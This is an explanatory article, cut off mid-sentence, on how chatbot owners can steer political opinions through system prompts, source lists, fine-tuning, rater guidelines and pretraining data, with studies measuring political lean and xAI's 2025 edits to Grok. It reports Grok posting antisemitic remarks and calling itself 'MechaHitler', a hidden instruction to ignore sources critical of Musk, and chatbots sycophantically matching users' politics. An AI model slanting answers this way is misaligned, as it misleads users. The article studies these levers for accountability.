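# How AI owners can shift a chatbot's political opinions: system prompts, source lists, fine-tuning, rater guidelines and pretraining data

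## How a chatbot comes to express a political opinion, and how the opinion is measured

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok is a company's product built around a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. People ask chatbots about taxes, abortion and elections, and the answers often favour one side. The company that runs the chatbot can change which side they favour. It can rewrite the hidden instructions that the model reads before every conversation, or choose which websites the chatbot may search. It can also train the model on example answers, set the rules that raters use to grade its answers, or select the text it first learns from. Each of these is a lever, meaning a point in building or running a chatbot where its owner can change the political views it expresses.

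How much this matters depends on how far chatbots move their users' opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot that covertly argued against a participant's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up over eight weeks moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The effect of open persuasion also fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Owners seldom announce that they are shifting a chatbot's opinions, so the 1-point figure is probably the better guide to the effect on any one user, but an owner can reach hundreds of millions of users at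 once.

### From raw text to a live answer

"Should the minimum wage rise?" is a common question in American opinion research. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, specify a rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

A new model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, start out random. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets them. The model predicts each next word in a huge corpus of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the true next word more probable. Suppose the words "raising the minimum wage would" are followed by some benefit for workers in 60 out of 100 passages in the corpus and by lost jobs in the other 40. After pretraining, the model will give the two continuations roughly those odds. A company can change the odds by adding or dropping newspapers,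 forums or think-tank reports, so the choice of pretraining data is the earliest of the five levers.

A model that has only been pretrained does not yet answer questions. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, gives the example of such a model responding to "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany. Given the minimum-wage question, it might produce more exam questions, or a newspaper column arguing for either side.

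Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of example questions and answers, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Timoneda cites work in which about 13,000 pairs, and in another case only 1,000, taught a model to follow instructions that were not in its training examples. An owner can shift the model's opinions at this stage through the content of the example answers. If the examples on economic policy favour higher wage floors and stronger unions, the model's answer on the minimum wage will tend the same way, possibly even if no example covers the minimum wage, because models generalise well beyond the questions in the set.

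The next stage, preference training, makes the model more likely to give answers that human or AI raters score higher. In the version Timoneda describes, the model writes four to nine answers to each prompt, and human raters rank them from best to worst. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. The reward model then scores the assistant's answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights so that high-scoring answers become more frequent. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, an early assistant.

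Raters follow written guidelines, which strongly influence how a chatbot answers a question like whether to raise the minimum wage. If the guidelines tell raters to prefer answers that set out both the income gains and the possible job losses, the chatbot will be even-handed. It will take a side if they tell raters to mark answers down for "false balance", and which side depends on what the author of the guidelines believes the evidence shows. OpenAI publishes rules of this sort as its Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Preference training also teaches models to agree with the user, because raters tend to like answers that agree with them. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it means that a union organiser and a restaurant owner may get different answers about the minimum wage from the same model.

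Once the chatbot is live, the company's software assembles the text that the model reads for each question. The text begins with the system prompt, which the operator places before every conversation and the user normally does not see. One line there telling the model to lead with the effects on small employers would be enough to tilt the minimum-wage answer. For many questions the software also performs retrieval, which means it fetches documents, usually by web search, and adds them to the text. An owner can restrict retrieval to a source whitelist, a list of the only sites or accounts it may draw on. A chatbot that can find only trade-association reports on wages will write a different answer from one that can find only union reports. Companies may also block a question with a classifier before the model reads it, or alter the answer with a filter afterwards.

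Pretraining data, fine-tuning examples and rater guidelines all change the model's weights, while the system prompt and the source list change only the text the model is given. Outside developers use the model through its API, which often does not include the consumer app's system prompt. Their products therefore inherit any political lean in the weights, but not one that comes from the app's prompt. The system prompt still depends on the weights, since it works only because earlier training taught the model to follow instructions.

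### Speed, durability and visibility

Methods as different as editing a line of text and changing a training corpus can be compared on three measures. One is speed, the time from an owner's decision to changed answers for users.

Durability is how well a shift survives users' counter-instructions, later training and replacement of the model. The shift a lever produces may survive one of these well and another badly. For instance, a user might change the chatbot's position on the minimum wage with one sentence, but the original position might return in every new conversation for a year.

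Visibility is how easily people outside the company can find out that it used a method to shift a chatbot's opinions, and which method it used. Noticing a change is often easier than tracing its cause, although answers vary from one attempt to the next, so an outsider needs enough of them to tell a shift from random variation. Developers disclose only part of how they build their systems, as Timoneda points out, so an observer usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour.

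### Four ways to measure political lean

To tell whether a change to a chatbot moved it left or right, researchers need to measure its political lean. A model's political lean is the average score of its answers on a stated test, using a stated political scale, such as −2 for far left to +2 for far right. The test must be stated because the same model can score quite differently on different tests.

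The oldest method is the forced-choice questionnaire, usually the Political Compass Test. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", each with four possible replies from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. A weighted sum of the replies places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers who give the test to a chatbot generally tell it to pick one of the four replies.

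Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of that order in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They first gave ten models the propositions and the four replies without it. Four of the models never made a valid choice, and even the most compliant failed to make one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 of these non-answers, 63 argued both sides. The researchers then asked two of the models, GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model, to write freely, for example in a blog post, while still taking a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and the Mistral model did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition. About two-thirds of the changes that affected the economic axis ran from left to right, so both models looked further left on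 economics in the questionnaire than in their free text.

Röttger and colleagues also found that replacing the word "opinion" in the prompt with near-synonyms moved the scores by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends continued use of the test on similar grounds, citing earlier work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way across many questionnaires. The direction of a model's lean therefore seems fairly robust, but its distance from the centre seems much less so.

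*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which four small open models were fine-tuned on eight datasets, some political and some neutral. The models' test scores shifted significantly in most cases, about as often after training on neutral text as on political text. A shift after fine-tuning on partisan essays is therefore weak evidence that their political content caused it, unless a copy of the model fine-tuned on neutral text shows no shift.

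Questionnaire scores also measure a model's default positions, which a paragraph of instructions can easily override. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, gave seven leading models a 70-item questionnaire under twelve political personas, written into the system prompt, and once with no persona. The persona accounted for roughly 88 per cent of the variation in economic scores and 93 per cent in social scores, while the identity of the model accounted for under 3 per cent. The persona's share is high partly by design, since the personas ranged from revolutionary left to hardline right. Another audit, discussed in the same paper, kept the persona constant and varied the wording of the questionnaire. In that audit the identity of the model accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation, so models do differ in their defaults.

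The second method uses questions from opinion surveys. Real people have already answered these questions, so a researcher can compare the model's answers with those of Democrats, Republicans, graduates or the public at large to see which they most resemble. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions, for this kind of comparison. Röttger and colleagues object that it has the same problem as the first method because it relies on the same multiple-choice format. Survey questions are also specific to a country. A question about raising the minimum wage makes little sense in Denmark, which has no statutory minimum wage. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues instead used a Danish newspaper's candidate test from the 2022 general election and placed the popular models at the centre or to the left of it, according to the University of Copenhagen (2026), in *Researchers: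 Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*. Timoneda mentions a Swiss comparison in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 actual referendums.

With paired prompts, a researcher makes the same request about mirrored left and right topics and compares the responses, without asking the chatbot for its opinion. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, wrote 50 pairs of topics, such as labor unions and the Chamber of Commerce. They asked models to argue that each topic is good, bad, right or wrong, which gave 1,000 paired requests per model. They score each pair separately for symmetry of tone and for helpfulness, because a single score is easy to game. A chatbot can look balanced by hedging every answer, which makes it useless. It can also be helpful by adopting whatever slant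 each request invites, but then it is balanced only in aggregate.

Paired prompts are a fair test only if the two sides are comparable. Regulation and deregulation make a reasonable pair, but the list also pairs empathy with logic, and the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the far-right streamer Nick Fuentes. A model that treats those two men differently may be responding to a real difference between them. Equal treatment also doesn't rule out a political leaning. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage and still recommend the increase whenever a user asks what it thinks.

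At this scale, free-text answers are usually scored by another language model, called an AI judge. Its accuracy depends on how hard the judgement is. Röttger and colleagues found their judge 99 to 100 per cent accurate against human labels when it chose between "agrees", "disagrees" and "neither". Judges do worse on finer scales. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average of three AI judges on a seven-point left–right scale correlated with human ratings at only 0.626, though the researchers had deliberately chosen a difficult sample. Timoneda's two judges agreed least on gun control, with a correlation of 0.40.

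AI judges can also share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three AI judges score control answers on a scale where positive numbers mean left. The left-leaning control averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3, and the balanced one 15.5, though it should have been near zero. The judges agreed closely with one another because they made the same error. A constant error like this affects a before-and-after comparison less than it affects a claim that a chatbot is neutral.

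### Where the leading models stood in 2026

The best-known recent test is Schaul (2026), *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, published by the Washington Post in June 2026. It used more than two dozen questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. The Post sent the questions through the API and asked for answers of no more than 30 words. A reporter marked each answer as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. To check consistency, the Post put every question to every model five times and had an AI judge sort the answers. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98 per cent of cases.

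OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It favoured single-payer health care and higher taxes on the wealthy. Gemini nearly always gave both sides. Grok, which Elon Musk has promoted as "anti-woke", gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives more figures for the individual models, and Phan and colleagues' work allows a comparison with two other tests.

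| Model | Left-leaning arguments only (Schaul; The Decoder) | Even-handedness on paired requests (Phan and colleagues) | Position on a US policy axis (Phan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 90% | −8.0 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 82% | — |
| Claude Opus | 43% (version 4.8) | 90% (version 4.7) | −5.0 (version 4.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | at most 7% | 91% | — |
| Grok | more often than right only | 53% (version 4.3) | +3.0 (version 4.3) |

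The even-handedness column measures whether a model helps both sides equally, using a set of paired requests that Anthropic published. For the last column, the researchers had each model choose repeatedly between US policy proposals, then placed it on an axis where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney is at +9.5. Both reference points come from a language model simulating the politicians, so the numbers are approximate.

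GPT-5.5 is the most one-sided model in the first column and near the top of the second. Grok leans left in the Post's test but right of centre on the policy axis, and it is the least even-handed model by a clear margin. The release matters as much as the brand. On Phan and colleagues' own 50 pairs, Grok 4.1 Fast did best of the commercial models they tested and Grok 4.3 did worst. The leading models lean left on most tests in English, but their ranking depends on the test.

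An average also hides differences in how a chatbot responds to different users. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a political identity through small talk before raising an issue. On abortion, GPT accommodated every kind of user, while Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and rarely answered anyone else. Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives, although its predecessor, Grok 3, had accommodated liberals as well.

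The companies disputed the Post's results. OpenAI could not replicate them, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect how most people use its products and that Claude normally has more room for context. The 30-word limit cannot fully explain the one-sided answers, since Gemini fitted both sides within it. Testing through the API is a more serious departure from normal use, because Anthropic's website puts a system prompt about even-handedness before every conversation and the API does not. When Phan and colleagues added that prompt to Claude Opus 4.7, its tone-symmetry score rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent and its helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4.

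## Editing the system prompt

Editing the system prompt can change a chatbot's answers within minutes. The model processes the prompt with every question, and every conversation started after the edit uses the new version. The edit does not change the model's weights, so the company can bring back the old behaviour by restoring the old text.

Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the nonprofit CivAI, says editing the system prompt is attractive because it doesn't require a full update of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Other ways of changing a finished model take far more work. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* compares a prompt edit with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to almost anything. To build it, Anthropic had to find the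 parts of the network that represented the bridge and amplify them.

Companies often edit their system prompts, mostly for reasons unrelated to politics. Claude's was about 17,000 words long in the spring of 2025. Drew Breunig, who reviewed it, found many passages that he called hotfixes, short additions that correct a fault noticed after release. One identifies Donald Trump as the current president, because the model's knowledge ended in October 2024. A company could add a political instruction just as easily.

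An owner can also react to a single answer he dislikes. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilization was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning" (WBUR, 2025). Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a subject Musk campaigns on.

### xAI's edits to Grok in 2025

xAI's edits are the best documented, because Grok answers in public on X, the social network that Musk also owns, and because users several times got hold of the instructions. Most of these edits pushed Grok to the right or protected its owner, so the evidence on leftward prompts has to come mainly from experiments.

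The first case followed the release of Grok 3 in February. When users asked it who in the United States deserved the death penalty, it put Trump first. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI added a line to the system prompt that kept Grok from commenting on the subject while engineers looked for the cause. A day later, users who had asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X found an instruction in its displayed reasoning to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

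Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed the instruction and said the company had removed it once users pointed it out. According to Fortune (2025), he said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that Musk had no part in it. If that is right, one employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner, and nobody at xAI noticed before users did.

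The instruction had less effect than its author presumably wanted. Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the title, according to a Business Insider report that The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reproduced. The instruction ruled out some sources but didn't prescribe a conclusion, and the model's weights still contained whatever it had learned about Musk in training. By 13 April the answer had changed more thoroughly. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both replied that the largest source of misinformation was hard to identify, even when the question was rephrased. The Decoder took this consistency as a sign of a deliberate change, but it is impossible to tell from the answers alone which method the company used.

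The second case was much cruder. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, streaming services and Medicaid. xAI said a day later that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's code review. It did not say who was responsible. Platformer pointed out that Musk often makes similar claims about South Africa and had made several more just after the incident. xAI promised to publish its prompts, require a review of every change, and hire a 24-hour monitoring team.

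Even here, the instruction controlled Grok's topic better than its conclusion. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes a reply to a user who wanted to check a pitcher's salary, which contained nothing about baseball. The reply called the genocide claim "highly debated" and listed the arguments for it, but added that South African courts and officials had called it "imagined".

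The July case began in June, when Grok told a user that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were well substantiated. Within days, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

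On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic remarks. It linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism, named Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with it, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

xAI blamed a different change, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. The company said that at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code outside the model restored a set of discarded instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Its engineers then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour stopped, and identified three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.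 According to xAI, these lines made Grok repeat extremist views that were already in a thread. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

Critics questioned xAI's explanation. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison at first suspected the two published instructions from early July, but later noted in *14 posts tagged “grok”* that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in xAI's published prompt history. He also quotes Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt at all, since similar changes don't make other companies' models espouse Nazism. The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok’s horrific behavior* called the explanation a "flimsy excuse" and traced the episode to Musk's efforts to give Grok his own politics.

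Bicking's objection is compatible with xAI's account. If xAI reported its ablations accurately, Grok would not have posted those remarks without the three lines. But a prompt can only draw out behaviour that the weights allow, so the same lines might have had little effect on another company's model with stricter safety training.

### The New York Times test

The New York Times measured how the edits changed Grok's politics. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the successive system prompts that xAI had used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the method. This is much better than comparing old answers with new ones, because any difference beyond chance must come from the prompt as long as the model behind the API stays the same between runs. The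 reporters examined thousands of answers, which should have averaged out much of the random variation.

By 11 July the edits had moved more than half of the answers to the right, particularly those about the government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times, quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). A third of the 41 questions is only about 14, so the difference between topics is less certain than the overall move to the right.

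Individual answers changed a great deal. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the evidence pointed to the left. Not every answer on social questions moved left. On 8 July Grok answered that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but on 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two.

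*Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* (heise) reports that the first update after Grok's antisemitic posts shifted its answers significantly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. On 11 July, xAI instructed Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and Grok's answers began moving right again. On 15 July, the company restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

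Probably nobody at xAI wanted a third of the answers to move left, and the Times treated the shift as a possible limit on Musk's control. One explanation is that the instructions named no positions. An order to be politically incorrect and distrust the media doesn't mention abortion, so the model has to infer a position from what it learned in training. Distrust of established opinion may suggest less government when the question is about taxes, but it could just as well suggest that the state should leave women alone when the question is about abortion.

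The Times also put its questions to "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. The answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This suggests that Grok's slant in mid-2025 came mainly from the prompt rather than the model's weights.

That may have changed since. In October 2026 Convovo published a study, done with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, that required Grok and OpenAI's GPT to choose, through the API, between the candidates in almost 500 American races. Grok recommended the Republican in 92 per cent of the tests and GPT the Democrat in 97 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). Choosing a candidate is a different task from answering a survey question, so the two results do not strictly conflict.

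Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports two details that make the cause harder to identify. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, which suggests that the sources it found strongly influenced its recommendations. Some requests to Grok also carried extra instructions that the researchers had not written, so an API without the consumer app's prompt may still have a prompt of its own.

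### How far a persona can move a model

The Grok edits that drew attention were a line or two in a longer prompt, whereas Bućan and colleagues gave the model a whole political character. Their twelve personas cover the economic left, the economic right, social libertarianism and social authoritarianism, each at three strengths from moderate to extreme. Each persona is 70 to 250 words long and written in the second person ("You believe..."). The extreme economic-left persona, for instance, treats all wealth as theft. In May 2026 the researchers put their 70 questions to GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, ten times under every persona and ten times under a neutral baseline. The models gave 63,700 answers in total, each one of five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

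The persona explained about nine-tenths of the variation in these answers and the identity of the model very little, but both shares depend on how far apart the personas are. An invented example makes this clear. Two models answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Under an extreme left persona they score 90 and 94, and under an extreme right persona 10 and 14. The overall mean is 52. To find a factor's share, one replaces each score with the average for its persona (or its model), adds up the squared distances from the overall mean, and divides by the same sum for the original scores:

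- The persona averages are 92 and 12, each 40 points from the mean, which gives 4 × 40² = 6,400.
- The model averages are 50 and 54, each 2 points from the mean, which gives 4 × 2² = 16.
- The original scores give 6,416, so the persona explains 99.8 per cent and the model 0.2 per cent.

If mild personas replace the extreme ones, the two models score 54 and 58 with the left persona and 50 and 54 with the right one. The models still differ by 4 points, but now the personas do too, so each factor explains half of the variation in scores.

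Bućan and colleagues concede the point for the persona's share but argue that the model's low share is a real finding, because a model that resisted its instructions would have raised it. Resistance would raise it, but the share due to an ordinary gap between two models that both follow their instructions shrinks as the personas move apart, as in the example.

The distances are more informative than the shares. On the combined economic and social map, where each scale runs from 0 to 100, the personas moved DeepSeek an average of 24 points from its default position, and Kimi and Qwen 33 points. Differences in how the models reacted to particular personas accounted for a further 8 per cent of the economic variation and 5 per cent of the social variation, several times as much as the models' default positions did. Even so, models from seven companies tended to change their answers on the same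 questions. Under the extreme authoritarian persona, the average rank correlation between two models' shifts was 0.79.

Prompts shifted the models' economic positions in both directions. The extreme economic-right persona moved them by 52 points on average and the extreme economic-left persona by 38. Six of the seven models started on the left, so they had further to move to the right. The left persona brought the models within 8 points of its target, and the right persona within 11. On economics, a prompt should therefore be at least as effective for an owner who wants a left-wing chatbot as for one who wants a right-wing one.

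To check whether the forced labels were hiding refusals, the researchers gave DeepSeek explicit permission to refuse. It refused only 5 of 420 questions (1.2 per cent). They ran this check on DeepSeek alone, so the rate may be different for Claude or GPT-5. The models chose "neutral" 38 per cent of the time at baseline, but only 2 per cent under the extreme economic-left persona.

The forced labels probably still exaggerate the movement. A model that would otherwise have set out both sides has to pick one word, and the persona it has been given determines which. Qwen, one of the two models that moved most, answered "neutral" to 82 per cent of the questions at baseline, so some of its movement was from no stated position to a stated one.

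### Why another study found little effect

Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Political Plasticity*. They expanded a 1996 questionnaire into 200 yes-or-no questions, half on economic freedom and half on personal freedom. One asks whether the state should stop using taxes to subsidise art. Their first system prompts were single lines, such as an instruction to behave like a person with a left or right ideology. The second set added a sentence on each of nine topics, including abortion, gun control and the death penalty. They then compared the number of yes answers under the left and right prompts.

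They gave these prompts to eight small open models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights each, and to three from OpenAI. Most of the models, including GPT-4.1, hardly changed. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Gemma2, an open model with only 2 billion weights, shifted clearly on both axes. Mistral's model shifted mainly on personal freedom. Even in the models that shifted, the average probability of a yes moved much less than the count of yes answers, so many of the changed answers were probably close calls.

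Model size cannot be the main reason for the difference between the two studies. Gemma2 is one of the smallest models that Bianchi and colleagues tested, and it moved, while the much more capable GPT-4.1 did not. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, also barely moved in English in a later experiment, where the researchers placed nine political example questions, with answers, in the user's message. (With most of the small models, four such examples had worked better than any system prompt.)

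The models' age fits the results better. All seven models in the persona study are newer than GPT-4.1, and the GPT-5 family followed its prompts in both studies. Developers have worked hard to make newer models follow system prompts, which would account for the pattern. Gemma2, released in 2024, is an exception.

Prompt length seems to matter little. The nine-topic prompt ran to at least 100 words, about as long as some of the personas, but did no better than a single line. Bućan and colleagues also wrote a 228-word persona with no political content, which moved DeepSeek by 4 points, compared with an average of 38 for four extreme personas. Tone could matter more, since their extreme personas sound like zealots while the nine-topic prompt reads like a summary of a party platform.

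The questions probably explain part of the conflict. The scales in Bianchi and colleagues run from less freedom to more, not from left to right. On personal freedom, a left-wing character might say yes to legal abortion and no to looser gun laws, and a right-wing character the reverse. A model could play both characters perfectly and give the same number of yes answers for each. This can't explain the weak effect on economic freedom, where left and right should give clearly different totals.

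Yes-or-no questions also introduce bias. When the researchers reversed the questions so that a yes meant less freedom, most of the models shifted in the wrong direction, and only Gemma2 and the GPT-5 models still shifted as expected. The researchers suspect that the other models had been trained on similar questionnaires. The political examples may also have made those models more or less likely to answer yes to any question. Either way, the older models' scores are a poor measure of whether they had adopted a political view. This test, too, put its examples in the user's message rather than in a system prompt, so it casts only indirect doubt on the system-prompt results.

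The persona study is the better guide to whether a prompt will work on a current model. It is less useful for predicting how far answers will shift in a live product, where they are free text and the system prompt contains many instructions besides the political ones. The Times test is closer to those conditions, and its prompts did not move all the answers in the same direction.

### Overshoot, uneven effects and repeated patches

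A line in the system prompt applies to every conversation, including many that its writer did not foresee. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how these systems respond. Whoever wrote the May instruction presumably did not want Grok to bring up South Africa in replies to baseball fans. An instruction to match the tone of a thread is harmless in most threads, but on 8 July it also applied to threads where users were trying to provoke Grok.

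Stronger wording does not reliably produce a larger shift either. In the persona study, five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers on economics under the extreme left persona than under the next strongest one. The researchers call this saturation. It could come from safety training that discourages extreme positions, or from a questionnaire with too few items to measure them. An experiment that records only the models' answers cannot distinguish between these causes.

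A system prompt can also shift a chatbot's opinions on subjects the prompt does not mention. In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues wrote four personas with positions on economics and state power but none on tradition versus progress. Each model's score on that third axis still varied by 32 to 62 points across the personas, and the authoritarian-right persona moved all seven models to the traditional side. An owner who asks for free markets and a strong state may therefore also get conservative views on the family. However, Grok's social answers moved in the opposite direction from its economic ones, so these views may shift together only when the prompt describes a detailed character, not when it gives a vague instruction.

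Some combinations of positions on the two axes are hard to produce with a prompt. When the follow-up personas specified a position on both axes at once, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed fairly close to their defaults, while GPT-5, Grok, Kimi and Qwen reached all four corners. To get a position that prompting can't produce, an owner would have to change the model's weights.

When a system prompt doesn't work as intended, the easiest fix is to add another line, and xAI added several to Grok's in July. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its name. xAI added a line telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later had to add the words "even when asked". Another line told Grok to form its views by "independent analysis", because it had been looking up Musk's posts before answering some contested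 questions.

xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts. But The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* reported that a version of it was in the prompt of Grok 4, which launched a day after those posts.

A patch to the system prompt covers the questions its author thought of, but the tendency that caused the fault remains in the model's weights. xAI's staff treated the line about the death penalty, added to the prompt in February, as a stopgap until they found the root cause. They came to see a prompt edit as a stopgap for Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk's opinions too, and the company said it would correct that in the model itself.

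## Choosing the sources a chatbot may search

Grok 4 got Musk's opinions by searching X for them. An owner can change a chatbot's answers without editing its instructions by controlling what its searches can return. This works only when the chatbot searches, but it does so for many political questions, because users ask about elections and bills that come well after the model's training ended.

### From the question to the documents

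Suppose a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise. The model first writes one or more search queries, such as "minimum wage increase employment effects 2026". The software sends them to an index, a searchable store of web pages that crawlers (programs that visit websites automatically) have copied in advance. The software then filters and ranks the matching pages and passes the top few to the model. The model writes an answer from those pages and from what it learned in training, and usually cites some of the pages.

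Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, tracked what five leading models searched for and cited before the American midterms. On each of the last 18 days of the campaign, they asked every model the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races, recording more than 15,750 answers. The models searched for different things. Claude looked for polls in 30 per cent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6 per cent, while GPT and Gemini hardly looked for polls and concentrated on positions. The models also cited different kinds of pages. About a quarter of GPT's citations were government websites and almost a fifth were the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either, and more than half of its citations were news. On the same question and the same day, most pairs of models had less than 10 per cent of their sources in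 common. There is therefore no standard set of sources that would make an owner's interference stand out.

An owner can interfere at any of these steps. The bluntest method is a whitelist, which limits the chatbot to approved sources. With a blocklist, the software discards pages from the listed sites. If an owner blocked trade union websites, an answer about the minimum wage could still cite newspapers, universities and government statistics, and few users would notice that the unions were missing.

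An owner can influence the results more subtly with ranking weights. A search system scores each page for relevance, and the owner can multiply that score by a weight for the page's site. In an invented example, a union's report on the minimum wage scores 0.80 and a trade association's report scores 0.70. If the owner gives the association's site a weight of 1.2, its report scores 0.84 and ranks above the union's. If the software passes only five pages to the model, a page that drops from fifth place to sixth has no effect on the answer, whereas a person scrolling through the results might still read it.

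Licensing deals can have a similar effect. Many publishers tell AI crawlers not to read their sites, but an AI company can buy access. Its chatbot will then have more material from the publishers the company has paid than from others, whether or not anyone considered their politics. In the Convovo study of election recommendations, GPT relied on Wikipedia and on outlets that have content partnerships with OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK. The partnerships may not be the reason. Miyazaki and Thompson found that GPT used the Associated Press more than any other news outlet, and the Associated Press would rank high in almost any search for election news.

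An owner can also use the system prompt to tell the model which sources or accounts to look for. This changes the query, so unwanted pages never appear in the results.

### Truth Social's search tool

The best-known case of restricted sources is Truth Search AI. Trump Media & Technology Group, which owns Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, launched it on 6 August 2025. The company built it with the API of Perplexity, an AI search company that lets API customers choose the sources for their answers. 404 Media's *Trump Is Launching an AI Search Engine Powered by Perplexity* reported that Devin Nunes, Trump Media's chief executive, said the tool would make Truth Social "an even more vital element in the Patriot Economy". eWeek's *Truth Search AI Launches Through Trump Media Partnership With Perplexity* quoted Perplexity's Dmitry Shevelenko, who promised "direct, reliable answers with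 transparent citations".

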